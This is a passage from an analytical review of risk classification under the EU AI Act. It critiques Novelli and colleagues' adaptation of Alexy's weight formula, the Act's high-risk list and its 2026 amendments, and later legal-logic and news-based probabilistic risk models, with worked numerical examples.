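Every score is 1, 2, 4 or 16. For the interference Ix, these stand for the minimal, limited, high and unacceptable categories. For the importance Cy, they stand for light, moderate, severe and major. The abstract weights use the same numbers. Novelli and colleagues suggest that W should lie between 1 and 4. The category is too strict if W is above 4, because the rules sacrifice too much of x, and too lenient if W is below 1. HSE leaves open how far the loss from a restriction may exceed its benefit, and the suggested range allows a loss of up to four times the benefit.

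### The reoffending example

For the ban, the formula gives

(16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4,

which is just inside the range, and Novelli and colleagues conclude that the "unacceptable" category is appropriate. They do not try the other categories. With the score for "high", the result is

(4 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 1,

which passes too. So the test does not tell a regulator whether to ban the software or allow it under strict conditions, and this is the very choice on which the European Commission's draft and Parliament's text differed.

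If the two abstract weights are equal, they cancel out and W is Ix divided by Cy. The table shows the results for every combination, with those in the accepted range in bold.

| Importance of protecting y | Unacceptable (16) | High (4) | Limited (2) | Minimal (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 16 | **4** | **2** | **1** |
| Moderate (2) | 8 | **2** | **1** | 0.5 |
| Severe (4) | **4** | **1** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
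| Major (16) | **1** | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Only the last row has just one category that passes the test. When the concern is light, a regulator could justify anything from a voluntary code to the full set of high-risk duties.

The published example also contains some small errors. It gives the "high-risk" category a score of 16, which is the score for "unacceptable", and it names safety as the principle but then describes interference with legal certainty. An earlier illustration uses a score of 8, which is not on the scale. Novelli and colleagues call the scale a geometric sequence, but a geometric sequence that starts with 1, 2 and 4 would continue with 8. These errors are easy to correct, and none of them explains why two categories pass.

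### What changed on the way from Alexy

In Alexy's version, a result above 1 means that the restricted principle outweighs the reason for restricting it, and the measure is unconstitutional. A result of 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the legislature free to choose. Novelli and colleagues accept results up to 4, so they would allow a severe restriction for the sake of a light concern, which scores 4/1 = 4. Alexy would consider this clearly disproportionate. The wider range may suit ALARP, which deliberately favours safety, but Alexy's theory does not support it.

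The lower limit is a bigger departure. On Alexy's scale of 1, 2 and 4, the German tobacco warnings score 1/4, because a light interference serves a very important aim. Alexy considers them clearly proportionate. Under the range of 1 to 4 they would fail as too lenient, whereas a total ban, at 4/4 = 1, would pass. The lower limit turns a test of whether a restriction goes too far into a test of whether it goes far enough, and the ratio is not suited to that. An inspector applying ALARP would ask what the next measure up would cost and how much more risk it would remove, rather than conclude from the low cost of the warnings that a ban was needed.

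The adapted formula leaves that question out. For Alexy, the importance of protecting a principle is the harm it would suffer if the state dropped the restriction. Applied to the choice between a ban and strict conditions, this would be only the protection that a ban adds to what strict conditions already provide. Novelli and colleagues instead base Cy on the size of the risk in the scenario, so it stays the same whichever category the regulator is testing. If strict conditions already prevented nearly all wrongful detentions, the added protection from a ban might be light, which would set Cy at 1. The ban would then score (16 × 4) / (1 × 4) = 16 and fail. Comparing each category with the next one down would therefore help with the choice that the published version leaves open.

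The interference score has a related problem. Each category has a fixed value of Ix, so every ban counts as 16 points of interference with public safety, even a ban on a program that predicts no better than chance. Banning that program would in practice interfere only lightly with safety, and scoring it that way would give (1 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 0.25. Under the range, the ban would then be too lenient, although no stricter category exists. Fixing the value in advance is odd, since the scenario model was meant to judge each system by its circumstances.

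For simplicity, Novelli and colleagues also leave out a factor in Alexy's full formula that measures how reliable each side's factual assumptions are. Alexy scores reliable assumptions as 1, plausible ones as ½ and those that are not evidently false as ¼. Suppose that the harm to defendants is well documented and it is only plausible that the software makes the public safer. The ban then scores (16 × 4 × ½) / (4 × 4 × 1) = 2 and passes comfortably. If instead the safety benefit is well documented and the harm is only plausible, the score is (16 × 4 × 1) / (4 × 4 × ½) = 8 and the ban fails. Because the technology has such a short record, this factor is probably the most important one to keep.

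### Can rights share a scale?

The more basic objection is that public safety and a defendant's rights have no common unit. Jürgen Habermas, whom Alexy quotes, held that courts have no rational standards for such weighing and do it arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy replies that judges compare how much each consideration matters under the constitution, rather than comparing the considerations directly, and give reasons that others can dispute. The tobacco and magazine cases show that this can work, at least where the difference is large. It is less clear how well they represent German practice. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that Alexy's account only partly fits the court's case law, and fits badly where the court strikes down a statute.

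*How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* objects that the formula needs more than a ranking of interferences. Ranking them as light, moderate or serious takes only an ordinal scale, but multiplying and dividing require a ratio scale, like those for weight and length, on which one interference could be four times worse than another. It is doubtful that constitutional values have such a scale. Alexy largely concedes this, saying that legal scales can make only crude distinctions. The numbers in *On Balancing and Subsumption* illustrate the structure of an argument whose premises are judgements.

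In the 2024 method, a category stands only if its score is no higher than 4, so the choice of scale can change the result. If the competing principle is of moderate importance (2) and both abstract weights are 4, a ban with the top score of 16 comes to (16 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 8 and fails. If the top score were 8, as in a true geometric sequence, the same ban would come to (8 × 4) / (2 × 4) = 4 and pass. Both scales put the four categories in the same order, and no fact about the software or the defendants favours one scale over the other.

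Novelli and colleagues anticipate the objection. They accept that nobody can assign binding values to EU rights in advance, and that attempts to rank those rights strictly have failed. They say they used numbers for clarity and that an assessor could instead compare the same factors by preference or rough magnitude. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen for the view that people can choose rationally even between values with no common measure.

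An ordinal comparison is enough for some decisions. If strict conditions protect defendants as well as a ban would and sacrifice less public safety, they are the better choice, and this is clear without a number. This is the necessity part of the test. An ordinal comparison can't settle the choice when the ban protects defendants better but sacrifices more safety, which is the usual situation when people disagree about a ban. It also can't support the range of 1 to 4, because "up to four times" has no meaning on a scale that only ranks. A regulator could say in words that a restriction is grossly disproportionate when a serious interference serves only a light concern, and would then have to justify calling the interference serious and the concern light. From 2025, researchers tried something closer to this by replacing the scores with legal logic.

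## What the AI Act as adopted still fixes in advance, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act that the EU adopted in June 2024 addresses part of the 2023 objection. Companies can now argue that a use on the high-risk list is harmless in their case, and some organisations have to assess a system in the setting where they will use it. But the risk category still depends mainly on the purpose intended by the provider, which is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

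Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as it now stands. The Act's definition of risk mentions only probability and severity, and other provisions bring in the four determinants.

| Provision | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Response | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk list (Article 6, Annex III) | Assumed from the use | Assumed from the use | Assumed from the use | Human review, in one exception | None |
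| Changes to the list (Article 7) | Autonomy, data, harm already reported | Extent of use, number of people | Dependence, imbalance of power, age | Existing law | None |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Known and foreseeable risks | Health, safety, rights | Children and other vulnerable groups | Design changes, safeguards, information | Between safeguards |
| Rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Specific risks of harm | Groups affected, length and frequency of use | Only through the context | Human oversight, complaints | None |
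| Systemic-risk models (Article 51) | Computing power, capabilities | Number of users, if the Commission designates a model | None | None | None |

### The list and its exceptions

The adopted Act keeps the draft's two routes into the high-risk category, through product safety law and through the list of uses in Annex III, which still covers the same eight areas.

Lawmakers did fill some gaps in the list, which now includes software that prices life or health insurance, but not car insurance. To settle the argument over software that predicts reoffending, they split it into two categories. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and treats police tools that also use other evidence as high-risk. The category therefore depends on one driver of the hazard, the kind of evidence behind the prediction, and not on how easily a defendant can challenge the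 result.

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. A program that only finds duplicates among job applications could qualify. No exception applies to a system that profiles people.

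The four conditions are easier to check than the general test of "significant" risk that Parliament proposed in 2023, but they all concern how much the system contributes to a decision. An employer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by showing that it has only ten applicants a year, and a narrow task can stay exempt even if the people affected are poor and have no way to complain.

Companies still decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exception, which 118 organisations objected to in 2023. However, a company that claims an exception must record its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show the reasons to any national authority that requests them.

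The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. It missed that date and in May published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) for comment, with a final version to follow. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the comment period ran until 23 June and that providers must describe a clear and unambiguous intended purpose. In late July, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026* (2026) still treated the draft as the reference text.

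The draft contradicts the scenario model on human involvement. In the scenario model, a person who checks the results is a response and can lower the rating. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that human involvement does not affect the classification, because it cannot change a system's purpose or area of use. Under the guidelines, human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

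### Changing the list

The Commission can amend Annex III without new legislation. It must review the list every year (European Commission, 2025). The 2021 draft let it only add uses, but it can now remove them too.

Its criteria for doing so cover more of the determinants than any other part of the Act. They keep the draft's criteria on exposure, vulnerability and existing law. Securiti's *Article 7* also mentions whether the outcome is reversible, and harm to health or safety does not count as easily reversible. The legal text in *Article 7* adds the size and likelihood of a system's benefits. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection.

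The criteria do not require the Commission to consider how these factors combine, so this part of the 2023 objection still holds. The Commission still cannot add a use outside the eight areas, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* shows. For example, it could not add a companion chatbot that made lonely teenagers dependent on it, however strong the evidence of harm, because the chatbot would fit none of those areas. The ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities might apply in severe cases, but otherwise the Act would only require that the teenagers be told they were talking to a machine.

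### Assessment inside the high-risk category

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life. The provider has to consider normal use and foreseeable misuse, which Osborne Clarke's text defines to include uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. The provider also has to consider whether the system is likely to affect children or other vulnerable groups.

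Article 9 covers some interactions too. Providers must consider how the required safeguards affect one another. For example, hiding applicants' ages from the person who oversees a hiring program protects their privacy, but that person may then fail to notice that the program rejects older people. Providers must also find the remaining risk acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. These can differ a good deal. If five independent hazards each have a 2 per cent chance of harming someone in a year, the chance of at least one harm is

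1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or 9.6 per cent.

If the hazards also make each other worse, the expected harm could be even higher. The Act provides no method for calculating the total, so a provider could find each of the five acceptable and declare the total acceptable without calculating it. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes unclear liability law, one of the extrinsic risks in the scenario model.

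The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 comes closer to a scenario. The organisation using the system, called the deployer, carries it out before first use. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect in that context, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It then reports the results to the national authority.

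A court, a benefits office or a bank that rates people's creditworthiness would have to make this assessment. Most private employers would not have to, even though software that sorts job applications is on the high-risk list. An alarming result does not move the system into a stricter category.

### The 2026 amendments

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by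 then.

The high-risk rules do not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. A change in exposure or vulnerability does not bring it under the rules. A provider could sell a program to one small firm in 2027 and to every large employer in Europe in 2029, and the rules would still not cover the unchanged program. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

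Other amendments did make classification depend more on circumstances. AI that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's separate machinery law by August 2028.

The largest step towards the scenario model came in the strictest category. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law now bans nine practices. The newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks it by selling a system for that purpose, or by selling one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. Two companies could therefore offer equally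 capable image generators, and only the one without safeguards would be breaking the law. Whether a system falls into the unacceptable category can thus depend on the response, whereas the response cannot change the category of a use listed in Annex III.

### One marking program in two schools

Suppose a company sells a program for marking essays. A national exam authority uses it for an entrance exam that 40,000 people sit. Nobody rereads the essays, candidates cannot appeal, and a low mark can delay their admission by a year. A private language school uses the same program for a class of 12 adults. Their teacher also reads every essay, and the marks have no consequences outside the class.

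The scenario model would probably rate the program's risk much lower at the language school, where exposure and vulnerability are both smaller and the teacher can correct mistakes. Under the Act, the program is high-risk in both places, and the teacher's rereading does not change that. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current rules, which list education as the third area of Annex III and include evaluating what students have learned among the uses in that area.

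Now the company sells a version that checks marks after a teacher has given them and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. The Act's preamble gives this use as an example of an exception, so it would not be high-risk at the school or the exam authority, provided it doesn't profile anyone.

The categories differ only if the exam authority starts using the checking version to mark the essays. The authority has then changed the program's purpose to a high-risk one, so the law treats it as the provider, with all a provider's duties. Under the amended Act, the original company must supply documents and technical access unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the program into a high-risk system.

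| Version and use | Exam authority | Language school |
|---|---|---|
| Marking version, used for marking | High-risk | High-risk |
| Checking version, used for checking | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| Checking version, which only the exam authority uses for marking | High-risk | Not high-risk |

Under the law, the software's category thus changes when people give it a different task, but not when the same task has more serious consequences. Some duties still differ between the two settings. The exam authority, as a public body, would have to assess how the marking version affects fundamental rights, while the language school would have to do so only if it counted as providing a public service.

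### General-purpose models

The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in a separate chapter that has applied since August 2025. Developers of the few models classed as having "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

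A model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a short piece of text) that the model learns from. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

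6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴,

which is below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters and the same text, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

The amount of computing is at best an indirect measure of hazard, and it does not measure exposure, vulnerability or response. Critics point out that smaller models can be just as risky, and that France and Germany lobbied during the negotiations to keep two European start-ups below the threshold. Still, a developer can calculate the amount of computing before release, when nobody knows how people will use the model, whereas the scenario model has no comparable starting point.

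The threshold also creates only a presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a developer can contest it with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based partly on how many businesses and individuals use it, which is a measure of exposure.

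A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, tells developers which systemic risks to assess. It names four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over AI
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers who sign the safety part of the Code must always consider these four risks. They must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and use research, past incidents and what they know of similar models to decide which are systemic. A risk is more likely to be systemic if, for example, it could spread quickly, would be hard to reverse, or could trigger or compound other risks. Developers then write scenarios for each systemic risk they have found.

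This is the closest that the EU's rules come to the climate model. They can cover a new kind of risk without the Commission amending a list, and a developer cannot ignore the most obvious dangers because the rules name them. But the developer decides which other risks are systemic, and has an interest in finding few. Each scenario also covers only one risk, so a developer could write one about manipulation and another about cyberattacks without considering an attacker who uses a manipulative chatbot to obtain passwords.

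The Code also covers how a company organises its response. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment to make named people responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that this management works. Those people must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. An assessor could treat these responsibilities and resources as drivers of response, although they do not affect whether a model counts as a systemic risk.

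A company can gain a legal presumption that it complies with the Act only by following formal standards, not by following the Code. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, but it had begun to use its powers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

### Whether the Act is risk-based

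Some legal scholars argue that the Act is not truly risk-based, although its preamble describes it that way. They object that lawmakers never explained how they chose the eight areas. While preparing the draft, the Commission acknowledged that representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. These critics see the list as a political compromise, and they are probably right. But better evidence would be just as hard to find for a specific scenario, because an authority that lacks data on hiring software in general is unlikely to have more on one employer's use of it.

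The complaint about benefits is stronger. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefit outweighs it. A program that nobody can fully explain might therefore be acceptable if it found more tumours than one that doctors could follow. The AI Act also applies to such a device, but it is unclear whether it allows the same argument. The Commission has to consider benefits when it adds a use to Annex III, but only as one factor among many. Under the scenario model, assessors weigh benefits for each system, which is an advantage if they can do so consistently.

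The critics also doubt that anyone can measure violations of rights by degrees, since an act either breaches a right or does not. If they are correct, this is a bigger problem for the scenario model than for the Act, because the model scores the harm to each right from light to major. But courts do distinguish slight from serious interference with a right before deciding whether the interference is lawful, as in the German tobacco and magazine cases. The objection is stronger once a court has found that a program discriminates unlawfully, because no benefit to public safety should then make the discrimination acceptable.

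Other scholars defend fixed categories because the duties within them can be proportionate. The Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and accuracy to be "appropriate". These scholars compare the duty to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level with the British ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle. On their reading, the marking program's provider could design lighter oversight for a small language class than for a national exam, though both uses are high-risk.

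Proportionate duties are a reasonable answer to the complaint that the Act is too strict. They do less for people harmed by a system outside the Act's high-risk list, because the Act imposes hardly any duties there to adjust. A health app that does not legally count as a medical device may still give dangerous advice, but the Act would at most require some transparency.

The critics believe the Commission could correct much of this through guidelines and amendments to the annexes. It could, for example, add an exception for systems that affect very few people. Each such change would still apply to a whole class of systems.

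### Fixed categories in the scenario model

The scenario model was meant to reduce this rigidity, but it still places every system, however detailed its description, in one of the same four AI Act categories. Suppose one school's marking program learned from essays by native speakers and marks everyone else too low. Another school's program is accurate, but students have no way to appeal its mistakes. An assessor might rate both as high-risk. The high-risk duties on data quality would help the first school, but the second mainly needs an appeals procedure, and nobody could tell this from the category alone.

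The four categories also suit general-purpose models poorly. Assessing one model in a hundred scenarios could produce ratings in all four categories without showing whether the model posed a systemic risk.

Novelli and colleagues also want the Commission to list the drivers for each field, and that list could go out of date in the same way as Annex III. A list for education written before chatbots were common would probably have left out students who use them to write essays. If a marking program favoured chatbots' style, honest students would lose out, and an assessor who kept to the list might never check for this. The Code of Practice suggests a remedy, which is to treat the list as a minimum and require assessors to search for other drivers.

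It is harder to deal with a risk that arises between two listed uses. Imagine that 200,000 people apply for both a job and a loan, and that the employers' software and the banks' software each wrongly reject 5 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, the number of people who wrongly lose both is

200,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 500.

If both programs rely on the same faulty records and make the same errors, the number is 200,000 × 0.05 = 10,000. Each program's error rate is the same in both cases, so assessing hiring and credit separately would not reveal the difference.

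Unlike Annex III, the scenario model lets an assessor record such an interaction, but only as a rating for one program or the other. Raising both ratings would give the employers and the banks more duties but might not correct the records, which may belong to a third company whose database is not an AI system.

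## From scores to legal logic and incident data, 2025 and 2026

To use the scenario model, an assessor has to supply numbers that nobody has a good way to obtain. Two groups of researchers have since tried to make the model more usable. One group, which includes two of the model's original authors, replaced the weight formula with legal reasoning about which rights a use of AI supports or harms. The other kept numbers but took them from news reports of AI incidents.

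### Conclusions that new facts can overturn

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2024 method's four determinants and its two steps, estimating the size of the risk and then balancing it against the benefits. It treats the balancing as a qualitative judgement and reconstructs it with defeasible reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion even though every earlier fact is still true.

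Suppose a university concludes that it may run an AI system on students' records because the students consented. It then learns that nobody could apply for a scholarship without consenting. The students did consent, but the conclusion no longer holds. In classical logic, adding a fact can't overturn a conclusion that followed from the earlier facts.

In this approach, a right is a rule that applies by default, and a condition that limits it is a "defeater". Privacy counts by default against police use of facial recognition. A proven benefit to public safety could defeat that rule if the police had no less intrusive method. Data showing that the system was biased could defeat this justification, and the police would then have to adjust the system or stop using it. A later assessor could see from a written chain of rules and exceptions which of these facts the conclusion depended on, but could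 not see this from a score of 4 on the weight formula.

Ferrigno and colleagues combine this with "definitional balancing", in which a court decides the case before it and also states a rule for similar cases. A court might hold, for instance, that police may use facial recognition to look for a missing child only if every other method is too slow. Another police force could then apply the same rule. This would make two authorities less likely to rate the same system differently, though they could still disagree about whether another method was fast enough.

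### Layers of use

Under the AI Act, a system's category depends largely on a list of uses. Ferrigno and colleagues instead work down from general uses to specific ones. Law enforcement, for example, is a general scenario that includes facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence. For a general-purpose model that writes legal texts, the assessor would first separate uses such as judicial decisions and drafting legislation, then divide judicial decisions into summarising documents, finding earlier cases and predicting judgments. At the most specific level, each scenario is a list of features, such as whether the people affected have consented.

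Moving down these layers means describing a use in more detail. At any layer, an assessor can consider one driver or many, and one risk or several, so the layers do not correspond to the three levels of interaction in the climate model.

The layers help an assessor search for uses of a general-purpose model in an orderly way, but they don't indicate when to stop. Ferrigno and colleagues also suggest assuming that if a general scenario harms a right, no more specific version of it can promote that right. They consider this assumption reasonable but not essential. Yet a chatbot that gives medical advice might harm patients' health in general but improve it in a clinic where a nurse checks every answer. An assessor who adopted the assumption could not record that improvement, even though responses such as the nurse's checks are meant to produce it.

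### The scholarship example

The main example compares three ways of using an AI system that helps a university allocate scholarships. A scenario "promotes" a right if it supports its realisation and "demotes" the right if it prevents this.

| Version | Features | Rights promoted | Rights demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Students consent; the system stores as little data as possible | Privacy, non-discrimination, dignity | None listed |
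| Income | No consent; transparent; low income is the only criterion | Social assistance | Privacy |
| Performance | No consent; transparent; academic performance is the only criterion | Merit | Privacy |

Two rights may collide in some scenarios but not in others. Ferrigno and colleagues propose that rights collide whenever a scenario promotes one and demotes the other, though they admit this is debatable. Under this definition, social assistance collides with privacy in the income version, merit collides with privacy in the performance version, and no rights collide in the consent version.

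An assessor can use the logic to compare only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, and none of the three versions combines consent with selection by income. An assessor applying Alexy's necessity test would look for that combination first, because it might help poor students just as much without the loss of privacy.

To resolve a collision, the assessor ranks the rights for that scenario. If the scenario does not demote the highest-ranked right, the assessor adopts that right, and otherwise moves on to the next. Ferrigno and colleagues illustrate this with a system trained on clinical data, without consent, during a lethal pandemic. Privacy ranks first and public health second. Because the scenario demotes privacy, the assessor adopts public health. (One line of the printed example states that the scenario does *not* demote privacy, but the conclusion requires the opposite.)

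This rule identifies which right a system ends up serving, but not whether sacrificing the other right was justified. If the university ranked privacy above social assistance, the income version would still lead an assessor to adopt social assistance, simply because the university had not asked for consent. Any justification has to come from the earlier proportionality analysis, which the example assumes.

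The logic also does not represent how severely a use harms a right or how likely the harm is. A university demotes privacy whether it reads applicants' tax returns or all their private messages. Ferrigno and colleagues use the reoffending software to describe the four determinants, but their rules leave the determinants out and define a scenario only by its features and rights. A collision between rights, where a use helps one right and harms another, is also not an interaction between risks, where two harms make each other worse.

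Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, suggest a way to restore some of these distinctions. An assessor would first rank how seriously a system interferes with rights, and could then estimate probabilities only for the more serious cases. This avoids the 2024 matrix's tendency to rate unlikely but serious harms as minimal. But a slight harm repeated across millions of people might never reach the second step. Gasiola and colleagues themselves warn that such harms can accumulate, for instance when many social media posts each affect a user's mental health a little.

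### The numbers return

In their last step, Ferrigno and colleagues use a score to find the set of scenarios that a developer should design a system for. A right in position *x* of a ranking of *y* rights scores *y*/*x*. The "degree of right impact" is the total for the adopted rights minus the total for the demoted ones, and the set of scenarios with the highest degree has the lowest legal risk.

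They give no rankings for the scholarships, so the following ones are invented. In the income version, privacy ranks first of two rights and counts for 2/1 = 2. Social assistance ranks second and counts for 2/2 = 1. The degree is

1 − 2 = −1.

In the consent version, privacy, non-discrimination and dignity rank in that order and the assessor adopts all three, so the degree is

3/1 + 3/2 + 3/3 = 5.5.

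The university should therefore design the system for the consent version, which seems sensible. But the score also depends on how many rights the assessor lists. Suppose the assessor adds two minor rights to the bottom of the income ranking, to an explanation and to a timely decision, and adopts both. The degree becomes

4/2 + 4/3 + 4/4 − 4/1 = 0.33.

The income version's score has changed from negative to positive, although no student is better off. Splitting one scenario into two nearly identical ones would count its effects twice. The score also does not include the number of people affected. The objection that the weight formula needs more than a ranking also applies here. Ferrigno and colleagues call these calculations heuristics and leave a complete formal model, with algorithms, to future work.

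### A program made from news reports

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) object instead that the scenario model comes without practical tools, so they built a prototype in ProbLog, a programming language that lets programmers attach probabilities to facts and rules. Users can query such a program to find which hazards involve a given AI system, or how often two factors appear together.

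The information comes from an archive run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works mainly on economic policy. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD then uses language models to identify which of the AI-related events are incidents, which caused harm, and which are "hazards", which it defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm rather than as sources of harm.

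Fumagalli and colleagues clean the reports and merge those about the same event, and a person checks the result. A small language model then reads each report and picks terms from a vocabulary the researchers compiled from the AI Act and an MIT catalogue of AI risks. The terms cover the AI system, its purpose, the organisation using it, the people at risk, hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures. The model also gives a short reason for each choice.

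To choose a model, they labelled 100 news items by hand and compared the labels with the output of gemma3, llama3.2 and mistral, three models that could run on a laptop. They selected gemma3 for its precision and the quality of its explanations. Precision is the share of extracted terms that are correct, and it doesn't account for terms a model missed. A model that found only one of three hazards in a report could still have perfect precision, even though the two missing hazards may be the most important part of the report for studying interactions.

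Finally, a script counts how often the terms occur together and writes the program. In one example, about software that screens job applicants, the program links a candidate's rejection to poor training, poor training to an annotation error (a wrong label in the training data), the error to ethnicity, and ethnicity to the legal principles exposed. A user can follow the links back to find a cause that someone could fix, which is useful when the archive has thousands of reports.

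But the terms do not quite match the scenario model. The illustration classes the rejection as a hazard, although for the applicant it is the harm. Every link also has the same label, "interacts", so a user cannot tell whether two drivers merely add up, compound or form a cascade.

The vocabulary omits response because Fumagalli and colleagues take hazard, vulnerability and exposure as the core determinants. Adding it would solve only part of the problem, because an archive of incidents contains many responses that failed and few that worked. If an officer notices that a facial recognition match is wrong before anyone makes an arrest, for example, a newspaper usually has nothing to report. The archive is therefore a poor source for judging how well human review prevents harm.

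### What the facial recognition figures mean

When a user asks for the risk level of facial recognition systems, the program returns 0.333 for unacceptable, 0.167 for high, 0.167 for limited and 0.333 for minimal. These are shares of the news reports that mention facial recognition and have a risk level, so a third of those reports describe a use in the unacceptable category.

The figures do not measure how likely a system is to cause harm. The 33 per cent for facial recognition, for example, does not mean that a system has a 33 per cent chance of hurting someone, or that a third of such systems are illegal. Any estimate of how often the technology does harm would also have to include people who use it without incident, such as most of those who unlock a phone with their face, and they never appear in the news.

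The program's categories also come from fixed rules based on the AI Act. In Fumagalli and colleagues' example, a system is high-risk because its purpose is to assess personality traits, its field is law enforcement and it targets people. A more vulnerable group of suspects or a better safeguard would not change the result. So the prototype counts how often each AI Act category appears in the news, whereas the scenario model was supposed to derive the category from the determinants.

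All four figures are multiples of one sixth, so as few as six reports could have produced them. If there were only six and they were a random sample, two unacceptable uses out of six would be compatible with a true share between about 10 and 70 per cent. Fumagalli and colleagues also give an example rule that issues a warning when the unacceptable share is at least 0.3. A seventh report in any other category would reduce the share to 2/7, or 0.286, and the warning would disappear even though the technology had not changed.

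### Links and chains

The program attaches a probability to each link, for which Fumagalli and colleagues print the formula

P(Source|Target) = Count(Source, Target) / Count(Source).

The left side of the printed formula is the probability of finding the source in a report that mentions the target, so the right side should divide by the number of reports that mention the target. It divides instead by the number that mention the source, which gives the reverse probability, P(Target|Source).

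The difference can be large. Suppose 50 reports mention opacity, 200 mention discrimination and 40 mention both. With opacity as the source, the printed formula gives 40/50 = 0.8, which is the share of opacity reports that also mention discrimination. The share of discrimination reports that mention opacity is 40/200 = 0.2. Someone who confused the two would think opacity played a part in most of the reported discrimination, when only a fifth of those reports mention it. Neither figure shows that opacity causes discrimination. The formula may be a misprint, but a user would need to check the code before relying on the direction of a link.

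The program calculates the joint probability of a chain by multiplying the probabilities of its links, because ProbLog treats separate probabilistic facts as independent. Four links of 0.5 each give 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. An assessor who describes the same events with an additional step gets a lower probability unless the new link is certain.

Multiplying the links can also give the wrong answer for a short chain. Suppose 200 reports mention poor training, and 100 of these also mention a wrongful rejection. Wrongful rejections appear in 200 reports altogether, of which 100 mention ethnicity. Both links are 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.25 for the chain from poor training to ethnicity. But if the 100 wrongful-rejection reports that mention ethnicity are the same ones that mention poor training, half of the poor-training reports contain the whole chain, and if they are the other 100, none do. The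 counts for each link are the same in both cases, so an assessor who wants to know whether three drivers occur together has to count the reports that mention all three.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. It also explains that modellers make this assumption because the number of correlations they might have to estimate grows quickly as they add parameters. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

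### What gets into the news

Fumagalli and colleagues present their program as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that a small or biased set of reports would distort the results, and recommend adding more news sources and texts written by experts. They also want to test larger language models on a bigger hand-labelled set. Their vocabulary and their rules for assigning risk levels are preliminary, and they leave how best to identify interactions to later research.

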